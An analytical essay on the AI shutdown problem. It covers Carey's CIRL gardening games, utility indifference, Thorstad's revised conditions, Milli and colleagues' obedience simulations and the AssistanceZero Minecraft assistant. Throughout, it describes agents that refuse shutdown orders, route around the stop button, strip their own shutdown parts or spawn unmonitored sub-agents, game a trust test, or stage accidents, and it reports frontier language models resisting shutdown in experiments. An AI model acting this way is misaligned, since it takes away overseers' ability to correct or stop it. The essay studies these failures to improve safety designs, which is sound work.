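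A designer could not prevent this by making R assume that H never slips. Her order would then have zero probability for both values of θ, and Bayes' rule would require R to divide zero by zero. Whatever R believed afterwards, neither value of θ would make weeding by hand the best action by its formula. Neth rejects the general idea of hard-wiring an agent to ignore misleading signals from people. An agent that rules out being misled would do badly at tasks such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and an inaccurate model of people can itself make an agent fail to defer.

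Milli and colleagues had already proved a general version of this point for a simpler repeated game. A robot that acts on an estimate of θ can follow an order only if some possible θ makes that order optimal. They warned that an incorrect model of human preferences could therefore have disastrous effects. In Carey's shutdown games, R will refuse to shut down, however often H tells it to, if R's formula makes shutdown worse than continuing for every θ that R considers possible.

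### Wrong priors and wrong discount rates

The only errors in Carey's games are sign errors, but he claims that a trivial modification would show the same problem with a wrong prior, and that a wrong discount rate can cause related problems. He doesn't work these cases out, but both are easy to construct.

The error can also be in the prior. Suppose R has the correct formula, 2 − 52θ, but is certain from the start that H doesn't care about bees. R then expects exactly 2 from spraying and treats every objection as a mistake. If 10% of robots have this prior and the rest are correct, the value of the game is again −1.05.

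This happens only if the prior is extremely wrong. With ε at 0.01, R obeys an order to weed by hand as long as its prior probability that H cares about bees is at least about one in ten thousand. R considers H so reliable that one order is enough to overcome a very strong prior. If the probability is smaller but not zero, R will obey after enough orders.

Suppose instead that the error is in the discount rate. Spraying brings 2 at once and, if H cares about bees, a loss of 52 six steps later. H counts the later loss in full, but R has a discount factor of 0.5, so it halves the loss six times and counts it as about 0.8. R therefore values spraying at about 1.2 even when it knows that H cares about bees. This is more than the 1 it would get from weeding by hand or the 0 from shutting down, so R refuses both orders even though it has the correct reward formula and may know θ exactly.

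### Would an error like this break any design?

An obvious objection to Carey's argument is that an agent whose reward has the wrong sign will behave terribly under almost any design, so it seems unfair to blame CIRL. A contributor to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an Alignment Forum post, calls misspecification a real problem but adds that "every method can fail if you implement it wrongly", although some methods are more fragile than others. The contributor also believes that CIRL's developers never claimed it would make agents accept correction under Carey's assumptions. Their paper "The Off-Switch Game" supports this, since its conclusion leaves the effects of model misspecification to future work. Carey accepts that the theorems hold when the prior and the reward function contain no errors.

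His numbers also favour his conclusion. If a proportion *q* of robots is faulty, the game is worth 1.5 − 25.5*q* to H. This is negative only when *q* is above about 5.9%, so with one faulty robot in a hundred, her expected reward would be about 1.2. The result that no human policy has a positive expected reward therefore depends on the 10% error rate and the loss of 50. But the numbers don't affect the result that a faulty R ignores the order, the one that matters for accepting correction. A low error rate only makes H less likely to need the button.

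An omission that looks minor in the code can cause the same failure as a reversed sign. If R's formula leaves out the bees, so that spraying is always worth 2, R ignores the same orders and does the same damage. But if the formula is 2 − 10θ, which underestimates the harm by a factor of five, R obeys perfectly because it still ranks the actions correctly. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to whether R will obey.

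OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a real sign error. The team was training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that human raters liked, when a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the model's output close to ordinary language. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that the raters would dislike. Because the raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

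This model had no way to resist a stop command and wasn't a CIRL agent, so the incident is not an example of an AI refusing correction. But the team noted that they could have prevented it with a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any rater halt the training. The cord would have worked despite the flipped sign because it doesn't depend on the reward. This is some evidence against the claim that such an error breaks every design.

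Carey's main reply is that people need a shutdown button when their other safeguards have failed, for example when a system is ignoring its operators. In his second game, H reaches for the button only after R has refused an order, which seems to be the situation Soares and colleagues had in mind. The fact that R works properly 90% of the time is therefore no defence, since H doesn't need the button on those occasions. MIRI similarly concluded in its announcement of the paper that even a system that learns its utility function needs additional lines of defence.

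A defender of CIRL could respond that R should be uncertain about its formula as well as about θ. This works very well in the garden. Suppose R gives the correct formula a 1% probability and the faulty one 99%. When H orders it to weed by hand, R infers about a 50% chance that the correct formula applies and she cares about bees. Spraying is then worth about −11, so R obeys. But the designer must have thought of the possible error to include the correct formula among R's possibilities.

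Carey argues that this approach can't be extended to every error. R would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values takes far too much computation. Designers will have to use approximations, which would need to be free of bugs and let R learn every important parameter in any future situation where its values might be wrong. This is a strong argument against relying on R's uncertainty alone, but it doesn't show how often real systems would contain an error that makes them refuse to shut down.

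The objection is correct that no shutdown button works under every possible error. Carey acknowledges that some part of the system must work correctly for the button to work. But designs differ in how much must be correct, and this one requires a great deal. The prior, the reward formula and the way R classifies actions must all be free of critical errors, because R uses its whole model to decide whether to obey.

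## Forcing shutdown and paying for it: four attempted repairs

An R that judges every order by a faulty formula is badly placed to decide when to stop, so one repair is to take that decision away from it. Carey tries this first, then tries three ways of changing R's reward for shutting down. The conference version of his paper has seven games, one per figure, and the gardening example has so far covered Games 1 and 2. In the other five, R still has the faulty formula one time in ten, and weeding, spraying and shutdown each have the same value to H as before.

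### An R that has to obey

Game 3 has the same payoffs as Game 2, but the programmers have hard-coded R to carry out every shutdown order. R knows this and is otherwise still a Bayesian IRL agent. The effect is the same as if H had a button that overrode R's choice.

H can now expect a gain. Under the policy Carey gives, H always orders R to weed by hand, and orders it to shut down if it fills its sprayer instead. A correct R weeds by hand, which is worth 1 to H, and a faulty one shuts down, which is worth 0. The policy therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

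Carey only needed some policy with a positive result. H can do better by using what she knows about θ. If she doesn't care about bees, she can order R to spray and let it go ahead, since both versions of R will do so and she gets 2. If she does care, she follows the policy above. Her expected reward is then

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.45

An R that always had the correct formula would give her 1.5, so the chance of a faulty robot now lowers her expected reward by only 0.05, compared with 2.55 in Game 2.

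R obeys in this game without having any incentive to obey, and Soares and colleagues' conditions concern incentives. The missing incentive makes no difference as long as R has to pass the button, but in Game 4 R can go around it. Suppose the stop signal reaches R only near the house, where R fills its sprayer at the tap. R can also fill up from a rain barrel at the far end of the garden, out of the signal's range, and is no worse off either way.

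A faulty R uses the barrel, because H might press the button by mistake. If ε is 0.01, the chance that she orders a shutdown at random is a quarter of 1%, since the button state offers four actions. R expects a reward of 28 from spraying, so going to the tap would lower its expected reward by 0.0025 × 28 = 0.07. That loss is very small, but R avoids the tap because it has nothing to gain from going there. H's best expected reward falls back to −1.05.

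A correct R does the opposite. Suppose H orders it to spray. There is a small chance that the order was a slip and she does care about bees, and if R goes by the tap, she can still stop it. The tap is then worth nearly 2 to R, and the barrel only about 1.8. The incentive that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found therefore survives in robots with the correct formula, but not in the robots H needs the button for, which avoid it.

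*Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains that an agent that can rewrite its own code has a reason to delete any shutdown function that interferes with its goal, and perhaps to hide the deletion. It proposes changing the goal as well as the code, so that the agent's own utility function favours shutting down after the shutdown button is pressed.

### A large reward for shutting down

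Game 5 keeps the barrel and the forced stop, and gives R a reward of 100 for shutting down, whichever formula it has. This reward is only in R's reward function, and shutdown is still worth 0 to H.

Because 100 is more than even a guaranteed 54 from spraying, a faulty R goes to the tap and shuts down. But a correct R does the same, without waiting for an order. H can tell it to weed, but the hard-coded rule only lets her force R to stop, not to carry on. She gets 0 in every case.

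A smaller reward for shutting down doesn't help in this garden, because no single value works for both a correct R and a faulty one. If the reward is above 2, a correct R shuts itself down, because gardening never gives it more than 2. If the reward is 2 or less, a faulty R still goes to the barrel, because its formula values spraying at 2 or more for either value of θ and an accidental shutdown can only leave it worse off.

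Soares and colleagues proved in a simpler setting that a payment can be too low or too high. To fix this, they made shutdown worth as much as the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. They added that a rough match may be enough when the agent would lose a lot by interfering with the button, but the match has to get closer as that loss shrinks. In the garden, the right payment also depends on which formula R has, which the designer doesn't know, so the payment would have to follow R's own expectations.

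### Paying R what it would have earned

Utility indifference removes an AI's reason to resist shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator. Normally, the AI would have to take control of the detonator before misbehaving. If it didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to do so, and the person could still destroy it.

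Armstrong's method doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's utility function *u*. Take an event *X* that can come out as 0 or 1, such as a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives if the result is 1. Where the result is 0, the AI keeps its old utility. Where the result is 1, its utility becomes

*v* = *u* − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀)

Here *E*₁ and *E*₀ are the sets of possible worlds that share the same history up to *X* and in which *X* is 1 or 0, respectively, and *U* is the average utility over each set. The first correction subtracts the utility the AI would expect after a 1, and the second adds the utility it would have expected after a 0. Both outcomes then have the same expected utility, so the AI gains nothing by changing their probabilities.

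Carey applies what he calls a very naive version of this. In Games 6 and 7, R's reward for shutting down equals what it would get, according to its formula, by carrying on from the button state, which is 2 − 52θ for a correct R and 2 + 52θ for a faulty one. A faulty R at the tap therefore expects 28 whether it shuts down or sprays.

The only difference between the two games is that using the barrel lowers R's reward by 0.01 in Game 6, perhaps because the walk is longer. A faulty R expects 27.99 from the barrel and 28 from the tap, so it goes to the tap, and H shuts it down. The policy from Game 3 again gives her 0.9.

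In Game 7, R gains 0.01 by using the barrel. Carey suggests that an AI system might find another use for the hardware or computing power that its shutdown button takes up, and he considers this as realistic as the small cost. A faulty R now expects 28.01 from the barrel, so it avoids the button and sprays. H's best expected reward is −1.05. H's values are the same in both games, and R's rewards differ by 0.02.

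The naive payment also cancels the incentive to accept correction in the robots that had it. In Game 4, a correct R had a reason to pass the button in case H had misspoken. In Game 7, it uses the barrel whenever she orders it to spray. If she does care about bees, a shutdown that saves them is worth −50 to R, the same as killing them, so R gains nothing by giving her a second chance to stop it.

### Why a hundredth is enough

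Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, notes that if an agent is indifferent between two options and one gets slightly better or worse, the agent will then prefer one to the other. (He contrasts this with a preferential gap, in which the agent has no preference between two options and may still have none after one improves slightly.) So if a payment makes R exactly indifferent between two routes, any small difference the payment doesn't cover will decide which one R takes.

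Armstrong's definition also shows why the compensation doesn't apply to the detour. His formula balances the two results of *X* but leaves utility unchanged in worlds where *X* never happens. By going to the barrier, R ensures that the question of a shutdown never comes up. Armstrong was aware of this kind of problem and warned that a self-improving AI might raise the value of defecting in worlds without *X*, which would defeat the purpose. He also preferred an event whose odds stay fixed, such as a quantum measurement, unlike a button that a person presses when she is unhappy with the robot.

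A more careful formula does no better in the garden. Soares and colleagues calculate a separate correction for each first action *a* that the agent might take:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*]

*U*ₙ is the agent's normal utility, *U*ₛ is the utility function that makes it shut down, and the agent receives *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*) if someone presses the button. The expected total is then the same with or without a press, for every first action. Such an agent provably shuts down after a press, and until then it provably behaves exactly like a normal agent that is certain nobody will press. *Human Control* (2023) describes the effect in the same way. A normal agent with the faulty formula that is certain nobody will press the button would use the tap when the barrel brings a loss of 0.01 and the barrel when it brings a gain of 0.01. These are the results of Games 6 and 7.

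The agent will therefore not give up even a little normal utility to keep itself or its creations able to shut down. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines respond to the shutdown button takes even slightly longer, the agent leaves that code out, however severely *U*ₛ penalizes machines that keep running. Arbital traces this to the minus sign in the correction. Anything that makes a shutdown go worse lowers the second expectation in the formula, which raises the agent's compensation by the same amount.

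The formula can even give an agent a reason to press its own button. In another example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it comes up heads and nothing if it comes up tails. If the agent only watches, the toss is worth 5 on average. Suppose the agent instead builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin comes up tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin comes up heads. Since the agent values its position as though nobody will press the button, it values building the arm at 10, even though the coin still comes up tails half the time. An agent that can't reach its button might do something destructive after bad news so that the programmers press it.

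Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, work on a related problem, an agent that will switch from one reward to another. Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Without a correction, the robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. A corrective reward at the moment of the switch cancels what the robot would gain later, so it goes back to judging people's ages. However, they note that the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. To make the correction more stable, they suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the later reward. This gives the agent a slight interest in the later reward again, but they expect that interest to be too weak to change its behaviour.

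*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents a design that it claims also meets the condition on sub-agents. The claim holds only under several assumptions, including some about how the designers physically build the agent.

### Exact indifference and the problem of ties

The last repair that Carey considers is to give R a reward for shutting down equal to whatever it could get by avoiding shutdown, and to keep adjusting the reward as that amount changes. In Game 7, a faulty R would get 28.01 for shutting down, the same as it expects from the barrel, so the extra 0.01 would no longer make it prefer the barrel.

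But the two options are now equal, so an agent that picks the one with the highest expected reward has no basis for choosing between them. R might go to the tap and shut down, or it might use the barrel every time. Carey points out that under this scheme R's preferred action will often be undefined.

A designer could add a rule that R follows H's orders whenever it is indifferent. H would then send R to the tap and shut R down. But R would be indifferent nearly all the time. The payment for shutting down always equals the value of R's best alternative, so R is indifferent in every state where it can shut down. It is also indifferent wherever its actions can change the probability of a shutdown. People want a shutdown button that works at any moment, and with such a button R would always follow H's orders, including mistaken ones. There would then be little point in building a robot that can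 judge for itself what H wants. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

A narrower rule might preserve some of R's autonomy. R is indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative, but not among all its options. H's orders could settle only the choice between the tied options and leave R to decide how to do its work, much as in the off-switch game. But suppose H cares about bees and orders a faulty R to weed by hand. By R's formula, weeding is worth 1 and the tied options are worth 28.01, so her order doesn't settle the choice between them, and R can still use the barrel. To prevent that, H would have had to order R to the tap, but she doesn't yet know it is faulty.

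### Which condition fails in which game

The table compares the games for the case where R is faulty and H cares about bees. The expected rewards are averages over all cases.

| Game | What changes | What the faulty R does | H's expected reward with good orders | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A shutdown order is only a recommendation | Ignores the order and sprays | −1.05 | R must have an incentive to shut down after a press |
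| 3 | R has to obey a shutdown order | Shuts down | 1.45 | None that Carey lists |
| 4 | R can also avoid the button | Avoids the button and sprays | −1.05 | No incentive to prevent the press; sub-agents must obey |
| 5 | Shutdown earns R 100 | Shuts itself down, as a correct R does | 0 | No incentive to cause the press |
| 6 | Shutdown earns R what it would get by carrying on; avoiding the button costs 0.01 | Goes to the button and shuts down | At least 0.9 | None that Carey lists |
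| 7 | As in Game 6, but avoiding the button gains R 0.01 | Avoids the button and sprays | −1.05 | No incentive to prevent the press; sub-agents must obey |
| None | Shutdown earns R exactly what it would get by avoiding it | Undefined | Undefined | Carey gives no verdict |

The entry for Game 3 is generous, since R obeys there only because it has no choice. Game 6 passes only because avoiding the button happens to lower the payoff. Game 6's figure is also less secure than the 1.45 in Game 3. If H doesn't care about bees and wants R to spray, R is indifferent at the tap between spraying and shutting itself down, so H can't count on getting her payoff of 2. The policy that earns 0.9 avoids this problem because H never leaves that choice to R.

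None of these games includes building a sub-agent, so Carey brings in the fourth condition by reinterpreting the detour. The walk to the barrier could instead represent R removing the parts of itself that it would need to weed by hand or shut down, leaving a machine that can only spray. It could also represent R building a second robot without a receiver for the stop signal and sending that one out to spray. The payoffs are the same under each reading, so a faulty R takes the corresponding action in Games 4 and 7.

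This is a fair use of the model, since the mathematics doesn't depend on what the moves are called. But it means the failures of the second and fourth conditions are the same failure described in two ways. The games don't show how R would behave if a sub-agent introduced new problems, such as uncertainty about what the new robot would do.

### Does an agent need to meet all four conditions?

Later writers disagree about how much to require of an agent. Thornley drops the condition on sub-agents but keeps the other three, along with the 2015 requirement that the agent otherwise pursue its goals competently. Benavoli and colleagues, in their paper on incomplete preferences, keep the ban on both blocking and causing shutdown. Their R has a move for each, and a safe R attempts neither.

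Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets weaker requirements. An agent must shut down on request and not try to prevent such requests, but only in specified circumstances. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown, because it may be good for an agent to encourage people to turn it off when its actions would lead to catastrophe. He sets aside sub-agents and the repair of broken safety measures. He asks whether the difficulty of shutdown supports the fear that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, so he focuses on circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to one.

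The loss of 50 can stand for whatever harm the specified circumstances cover, even though dead bees are not an existential catastrophe. Most of Carey's failures then remain. In Game 2, R doesn't shut down on request. In Games 4 and 7, R prevents the request by going where H can't make it. Setting aside sub-agents doesn't change this, since a robot that has removed its own shutdown parts can't shut down on request either.

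Thorstad's revision affects only Game 5. It is good that a faulty R turns itself off when it is about to kill bees that H cares about, and Thorstad would not count this against it. But the correct R also turns itself off and never does any gardening, which violates the remaining demand that an agent otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad takes this demand seriously. He criticises a training method that makes agents neutral between longer and shorter lives, because such an agent would still choose a length at random even if a longer life let it collect far more coins.

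Dropping the ban on causing shutdown also has a drawback. The ban rules out both honest warnings that something is wrong and staged accidents meant to frighten operators into pressing the button. Without it, only the demand for competence could rule out staged accidents, and whether it does depends on the agent's goals. An exception for honest warnings would give Thorstad what he wants at less risk.

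Thorstad's main reason for optimism is the one behind CIRL. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it found in the street, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent that generally prefers to keep running may prefer to shut down when asked, because the request is evidence that continuing would be disastrous. Thorstad grants that this fails if the agent is badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. He says that anyone who relies on this possibility must defend it. He cites Neth's objections to CIRL but does not discuss Carey's games, in which a faulty R is confused in this way.

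Thorstad also discusses evidence from language models. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4's figure fell to 2%. A faulty R would not have responded to stronger wording, so these 2025 models were at least not confused in the same way. But nothing was at stake in the maths problems, and a model could follow a clearer instruction without concluding that carrying on would do harm.

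The order of events also matters. In Thorstad's model, the person asks the agent to shut down before the agent decides whether to interfere with the button. In Games 4 and 7, R chooses its route before anyone has asked it to shut down, having heard only H's order about the weeds. Even an agent that would obey every shutdown request it received could still take the barrel route, because it never receives one on that route.

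## Obedience and reward in simulated tasks

Carey chose the errors in his games by hand and gave R only a few moves. Milli and colleagues had earlier simulated an R that receives a long series of orders. They measured how often R obeyed and what H gained or lost when it didn't.

### Obedience and autonomy advantage

The simulation uses a simplified supervision POMDP, in which R's actions don't affect the options in later rounds. Each action has a list of features, θ gives a weight to each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum. H knows the weights, which never change, and R has to infer them from her orders.

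R's obedience in a round is the probability that it follows the order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it can expect from making its own choice:

*A*ₙ = E[reward of R's action in round *n* − reward of H's order in round *n*]

Suppose H wants coffee every morning but absent-mindedly asks for tea one morning in five. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A blindly obedient robot, which follows every order, earns 0.8 a day on average. A robot that knows H wants coffee and always makes it earns 1 a day. Its autonomy advantage is 0.2 and its obedience is 80%.

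Theorem 1 states that the autonomy advantage of an optimal R is never negative. Such an R acts on its posterior mean, the average of θ under its current beliefs. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the action that is best for the average θ also has the highest expected reward. H's order is always one of the available actions, so R departs from the order only when it expects another action to do at least as well. The theorem assumes that R's beliefs are correct, so it doesn't apply to the robot with the sign error.

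Theorem 3 states that the optimal R follows every order if and only if H is rational. If H never errs, each order rules out every θ for which a different action would have been better. Her latest order is therefore best for every remaining θ, so R follows it. If H does err, R eventually learns θ well enough to recognise some of her mistakes and then disobeys.

The researchers drew each of the simulation's ten weights from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In every round they drew ten new actions, each with ten features from the same distribution. H is noisily rational with β = 2, so her chance of ordering an action is proportional to exp(reward/2). If one action is worth 2 more than another, she is about 2.7 times as likely to order it. By a rough calculation, she orders the best of the ten actions about half the time.

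With the correct features, R earned more reward than a blindly obedient robot, and its advantage approached the maximum possible. R became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. With these settings, R ends up ignoring about half of H's orders, which leaves her better off. When H is less rational, R eventually gains more because it has more mistakes to avoid, but it learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

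These figures don't distinguish between kinds of orders. The simulation has no shutdown action, so a high autonomy advantage doesn't show whether R would stop when told to.

### A cruder estimate that is harder to mislead

The R in these runs used maximum-likelihood estimation rather than the optimal policy. It picked the θ that made H's past orders most probable and ignored the prior. Milli and colleagues proved that a wrong estimate of H's rationality doesn't change what this R does, although it can change what the optimal R does.

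H's choice probabilities depend only on θ divided by β. If R believes β is twice its true value, its maximum-likelihood weights also come out twice as large. This doesn't change how R ranks the actions, so R chooses the same action as it would with the correct β. The optimal R combines H's orders with a prior, and β determines how much the orders count relative to the prior.

Suppose R initially gives coffee a probability of 80%, the drink H wants is worth 2 more to her than the other, and she orders tea. If R assumes β is 1, it expects her to order the drink she wants 88% of the time, so its probability for tea rises to 65% and it makes tea. If R assumes β is 2, it expects her to order the drink she wants only 73% of the time, so its probability for tea rises to only 40% and it makes coffee. A maximum-likelihood R makes tea in both cases, because H is more likely to order tea if she wants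 tea than if she wants coffee. If β really is 2, this R gives up some expected reward by ignoring a good prior.

The maximum-likelihood robot is also more obedient than the optimal R at the start. It follows H's first order if any robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. The optimal R might not, because a strong prior can outweigh a single order.

The Tetris game described by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows what this difference can mean for correction. Suppose the person wants one of two shapes. Only one next block makes sense for her shape, but that block would also be one of two equally good moves for the other. Their standard robot builds the wrong shape whenever its prior probability for hers is below one third, however rational it assumes she is. A maximum-likelihood robot would compare only the chances that she places this block under each goal, 100% and 50%, and build the right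 shape whatever its prior. But it would misread her if she wanted the other shape and placed the same block. A robot that expects her to be teaching avoids both errors.

In the drinks and Tetris examples, the right θ is among the possibilities R considers. If R's formula leaves out a feature, neither estimation method can restore it.

### Missing and extra features

Milli and colleagues gave the maximum-likelihood R the wrong number of features. When R lacked some of the features H cared about, it obeyed less than with the correct model, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning H would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot. When R had extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more than with the correct model, and its autonomy advantage still eventually reached the maximum.

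An R that lacks a feature cannot explain orders that depend on it, so it treats them as mistakes and overrules them with growing confidence. An R with too many features has more ways to explain an order as something H wants, so it takes longer to conclude that she has made a mistake. It can also learn over time that the weights of the irrelevant features are zero.

By a rough calculation for these settings, R does worse than it would by obeying blindly if it is missing more than about half of the ten features, even if it knows the weights of the others exactly. The threshold is this high because every feature in the simulation matters about equally on average. In the garden, leaving out the bees is enough on its own for R to do harm.

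Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of a more complex model. This is sensible advice, but extra features help only if they include the ones that matter.

### A trial period of ten orders

They also propose a way for R to detect that features are missing. For the first ten rounds, R obeys every order. In each round it also estimates θ from that round's order alone and finds the best action under that estimate. If these actions almost always matched the orders, R then starts acting on its own estimate of θ. Otherwise, it obeys in every later round.

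With the right features, R nearly always passes this test, because an estimate fitted to a single order ought to recommend that order. But if R has too few features, there may be no θ that makes the order best. For example, if price is R's only feature, its best choice is either the cheapest item or the most expensive one, whatever weight it gives to price. R's model then cannot explain why H would order something priced in between.

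In the simulation, an R that used this test earned more reward than the ordinary maximum-likelihood R when features were missing, and just as much when none were.

The test also works on the sign error in Carey's garden, if H and R repeat the game for ten days. Suppose H cares about bees and orders R to weed by hand every day. Under the faulty formula, R prefers spraying for every θ, so its own choice matches none of the ten orders and it keeps obeying. If H doesn't care about bees, a faulty R passes, but she wants it to spray anyway. This repair works only if her values stay the same and the trial does no serious harm. It also relies on a fixed rule, as the forced shutdown did. A faulty R that could look ahead would expect to earn more by passing, and might have a reason to tamper with its score. R has no such reason in the simulation, because it considers only one round at a time.

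The test can fail to detect a missing feature even in the setting it was designed for. With ten actions and randomly drawn features, nine features are enough to make any order best for some θ, so an R that lacks one of the ten features always passes. This matters little in the simulation because the other nine features account for most of the reward. But an R with five relevant features and five irrelevant ones would also pass every time. Adding features makes R more obedient, but it also makes the test less able to detect that relevant ones are missing.

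### A robot that passes and then does harm

Carey accepts that the test would stop some bad plans, but he gives a case in which R passes it perfectly and still ignores H. In each round H chooses between a good action *a*⁺ and a bad action *a*⁻, and the game then returns to its starting state. R's model wrongly lists these two actions as a single action *a*, and whenever R itself decides to do *a*, it does *a*⁻.

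Suppose the robot in the garden can spray either soap, which is worth 2 to H, or a pesticide, which is worth −50. R's model has only one action, "spray". For ten days H orders soap, and R carries out the order exactly as she gives it. Each day R records the order as "spray", which is also what its model would have chosen, so the model matches all ten orders. On the eleventh day R starts to decide for itself, chooses "spray" and uses the pesticide.

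H gains 20 during the trial and loses 50 on each later day, so her total after 100 days is −4,480, compared with 200 from a blindly obedient robot. Even if she orders soap on each of those later days, R's records will show that it has never disobeyed her. A longer trial would not help, because it would only add correct predictions.

Carey notes that *a*⁺ could also be the act of shutting down. Suppose R's model has one action, "stop", for both switching off and halting the wheels while the sprayer keeps running. R could then predict every shutdown order correctly and still never shut down.

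The example needs an unusual combination of faults, in which R does *a*⁺ when H orders it during the trial but *a*⁻ when R decides for itself. This could happen if orders go straight to the motors while R's decisions pass through faulty software. If the orders passed through the same software, R's score would still be perfect, but H would see the pesticide on the first day and could cancel the trial. A person watching the trial can therefore catch some errors that R's comparison misses.

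The test is still not a reliable safeguard when R runs it itself, because R compares its predictions with its own model's description of H's orders and so cannot detect errors in that description. Carey concludes more generally that a system that guards against some kinds of misspecification can still refuse correction when it has another kind.

### An assistance game in Minecraft

Milli and colleagues gave R ten actions and ten weights to learn. *AssistanceZero* uses a building game based on Minecraft, in which R has over 20,000 possible actions. The player, H, can see a plan of a house that R cannot see. Both can move around an 11 × 10 × 10 grid and place or break blocks. The finished house is θ. H and R share a reward of 1 for each block placed or broken that brings the grid closer to θ, and −1 for each that takes it further away.

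The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that adjusts behaviour by trial and error, but the resulting assistant built almost nothing. An assistant that doesn't yet know the plan gets most of its blocks wrong, and the reward also depends on what the human does, so PPO had little to learn from. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant that gets no reward for the human's blocks may have a reason to stop her from building so that it can place them itself.

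Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. Such a search needs to know what each move earns and what happens next. In an assistance game both depend on θ, which R cannot see, so a neural network estimates them. The network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs:

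- a probability for each action R could take, which guides the search;
- the total reward R can expect from this point on;
- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house, which serves as R's belief about θ;
- the probability of each action H might take next.

To choose a move, R simulates possible continuations. In each one, it picks an action for itself, draws an action for H from the network's predictions, and estimates the reward by averaging over its belief about the house. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it hasn't yet considered, where it uses the network's estimate of future reward. R then updates the value of every move that led there. After 100 simulations in training, or 20 in evaluation, R chooses mainly according to how often it tried each action in the search.

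Training adjusts the network to match the search results, the rewards, the actual house and H's moves. R therefore learns to infer θ by training on thousands of games in which the simulator supplies the true θ.

Playing that many games with people would be impractical, so the researchers compared eight simulated humans. The two that learned only to maximise reward built faster than people and predicted people's moves badly. Models that imitated people, based on 18 recorded games by five players, predicted their moves well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with search. After ten minutes it had completed 75% of a house on average, compared with 80% for people and 41% for the matching imitation model.

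Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models performed worst when paired with other simulated humans. One of those models approximates the noisily rational human that Milli and colleagues assumed. Their result covers cases where R assumes the wrong value of β, but not cases where a person's mistakes follow some other pattern.

### Results with simulated and real players

The paper compares assistants on three measures: how much of the house gets built, how many blocks the human places or breaks, and how much of the house the assistant builds. Besides PPO, it tests two assistants modeled on common ways to build AI assistants. The "pretrained" assistant predicts what the human will do next without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool does. The "fine-tuned" assistant is that model trained further to copy an expert human helper, as in the first stage of training many chatbots.

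| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human's block actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation with search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation with search | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation with search | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
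| Imitation with search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The trained network did just as well when it chose actions without searching ahead, so its lead over PPO didn't come from extra computation during play. The researchers did not compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the later stage of chatbot training in which people rate a model's answers. They argued that raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left.

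They then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order of the conditions varied, and participants were not told which assistant they had. Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the fine-tuned assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. The ratings are imprecise because the sample was small (the 90% confidence interval for AssistanceZero is 2.7 to 3.5), but the gap between the two AI assistants is much larger than that uncertainty.

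### Corrections without a shutdown order

The result most relevant to correction is how the assistant reacts when a player undoes its work. In one example, it builds the walls of a house too high. The player breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. The researchers had not programmed this behaviour, and it impressed participants. The paper doesn't report how often the assistant responds to corrections or how often it misreads them.

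As the CIRL argument predicts, R treats a broken block as evidence about θ and changes its plan because the evidence changes what it expects to be rewarded for. This works here because R's formula is right and R can represent the house with lower walls as a possibility.

*AssistanceZero* doesn't test either of the conditions in Carey's games. The assistant can wait, move, place blocks and break them, but it has no shutdown action, and the player cannot order it to stop. The test houses are new to the assistant, but they come from the same collection as the training houses, and the assistant always scores blocks by the rule that defines the player's reward. The researchers tested errors in the assistant's model of the player by varying the simulated player, but they measured only the effect on building.

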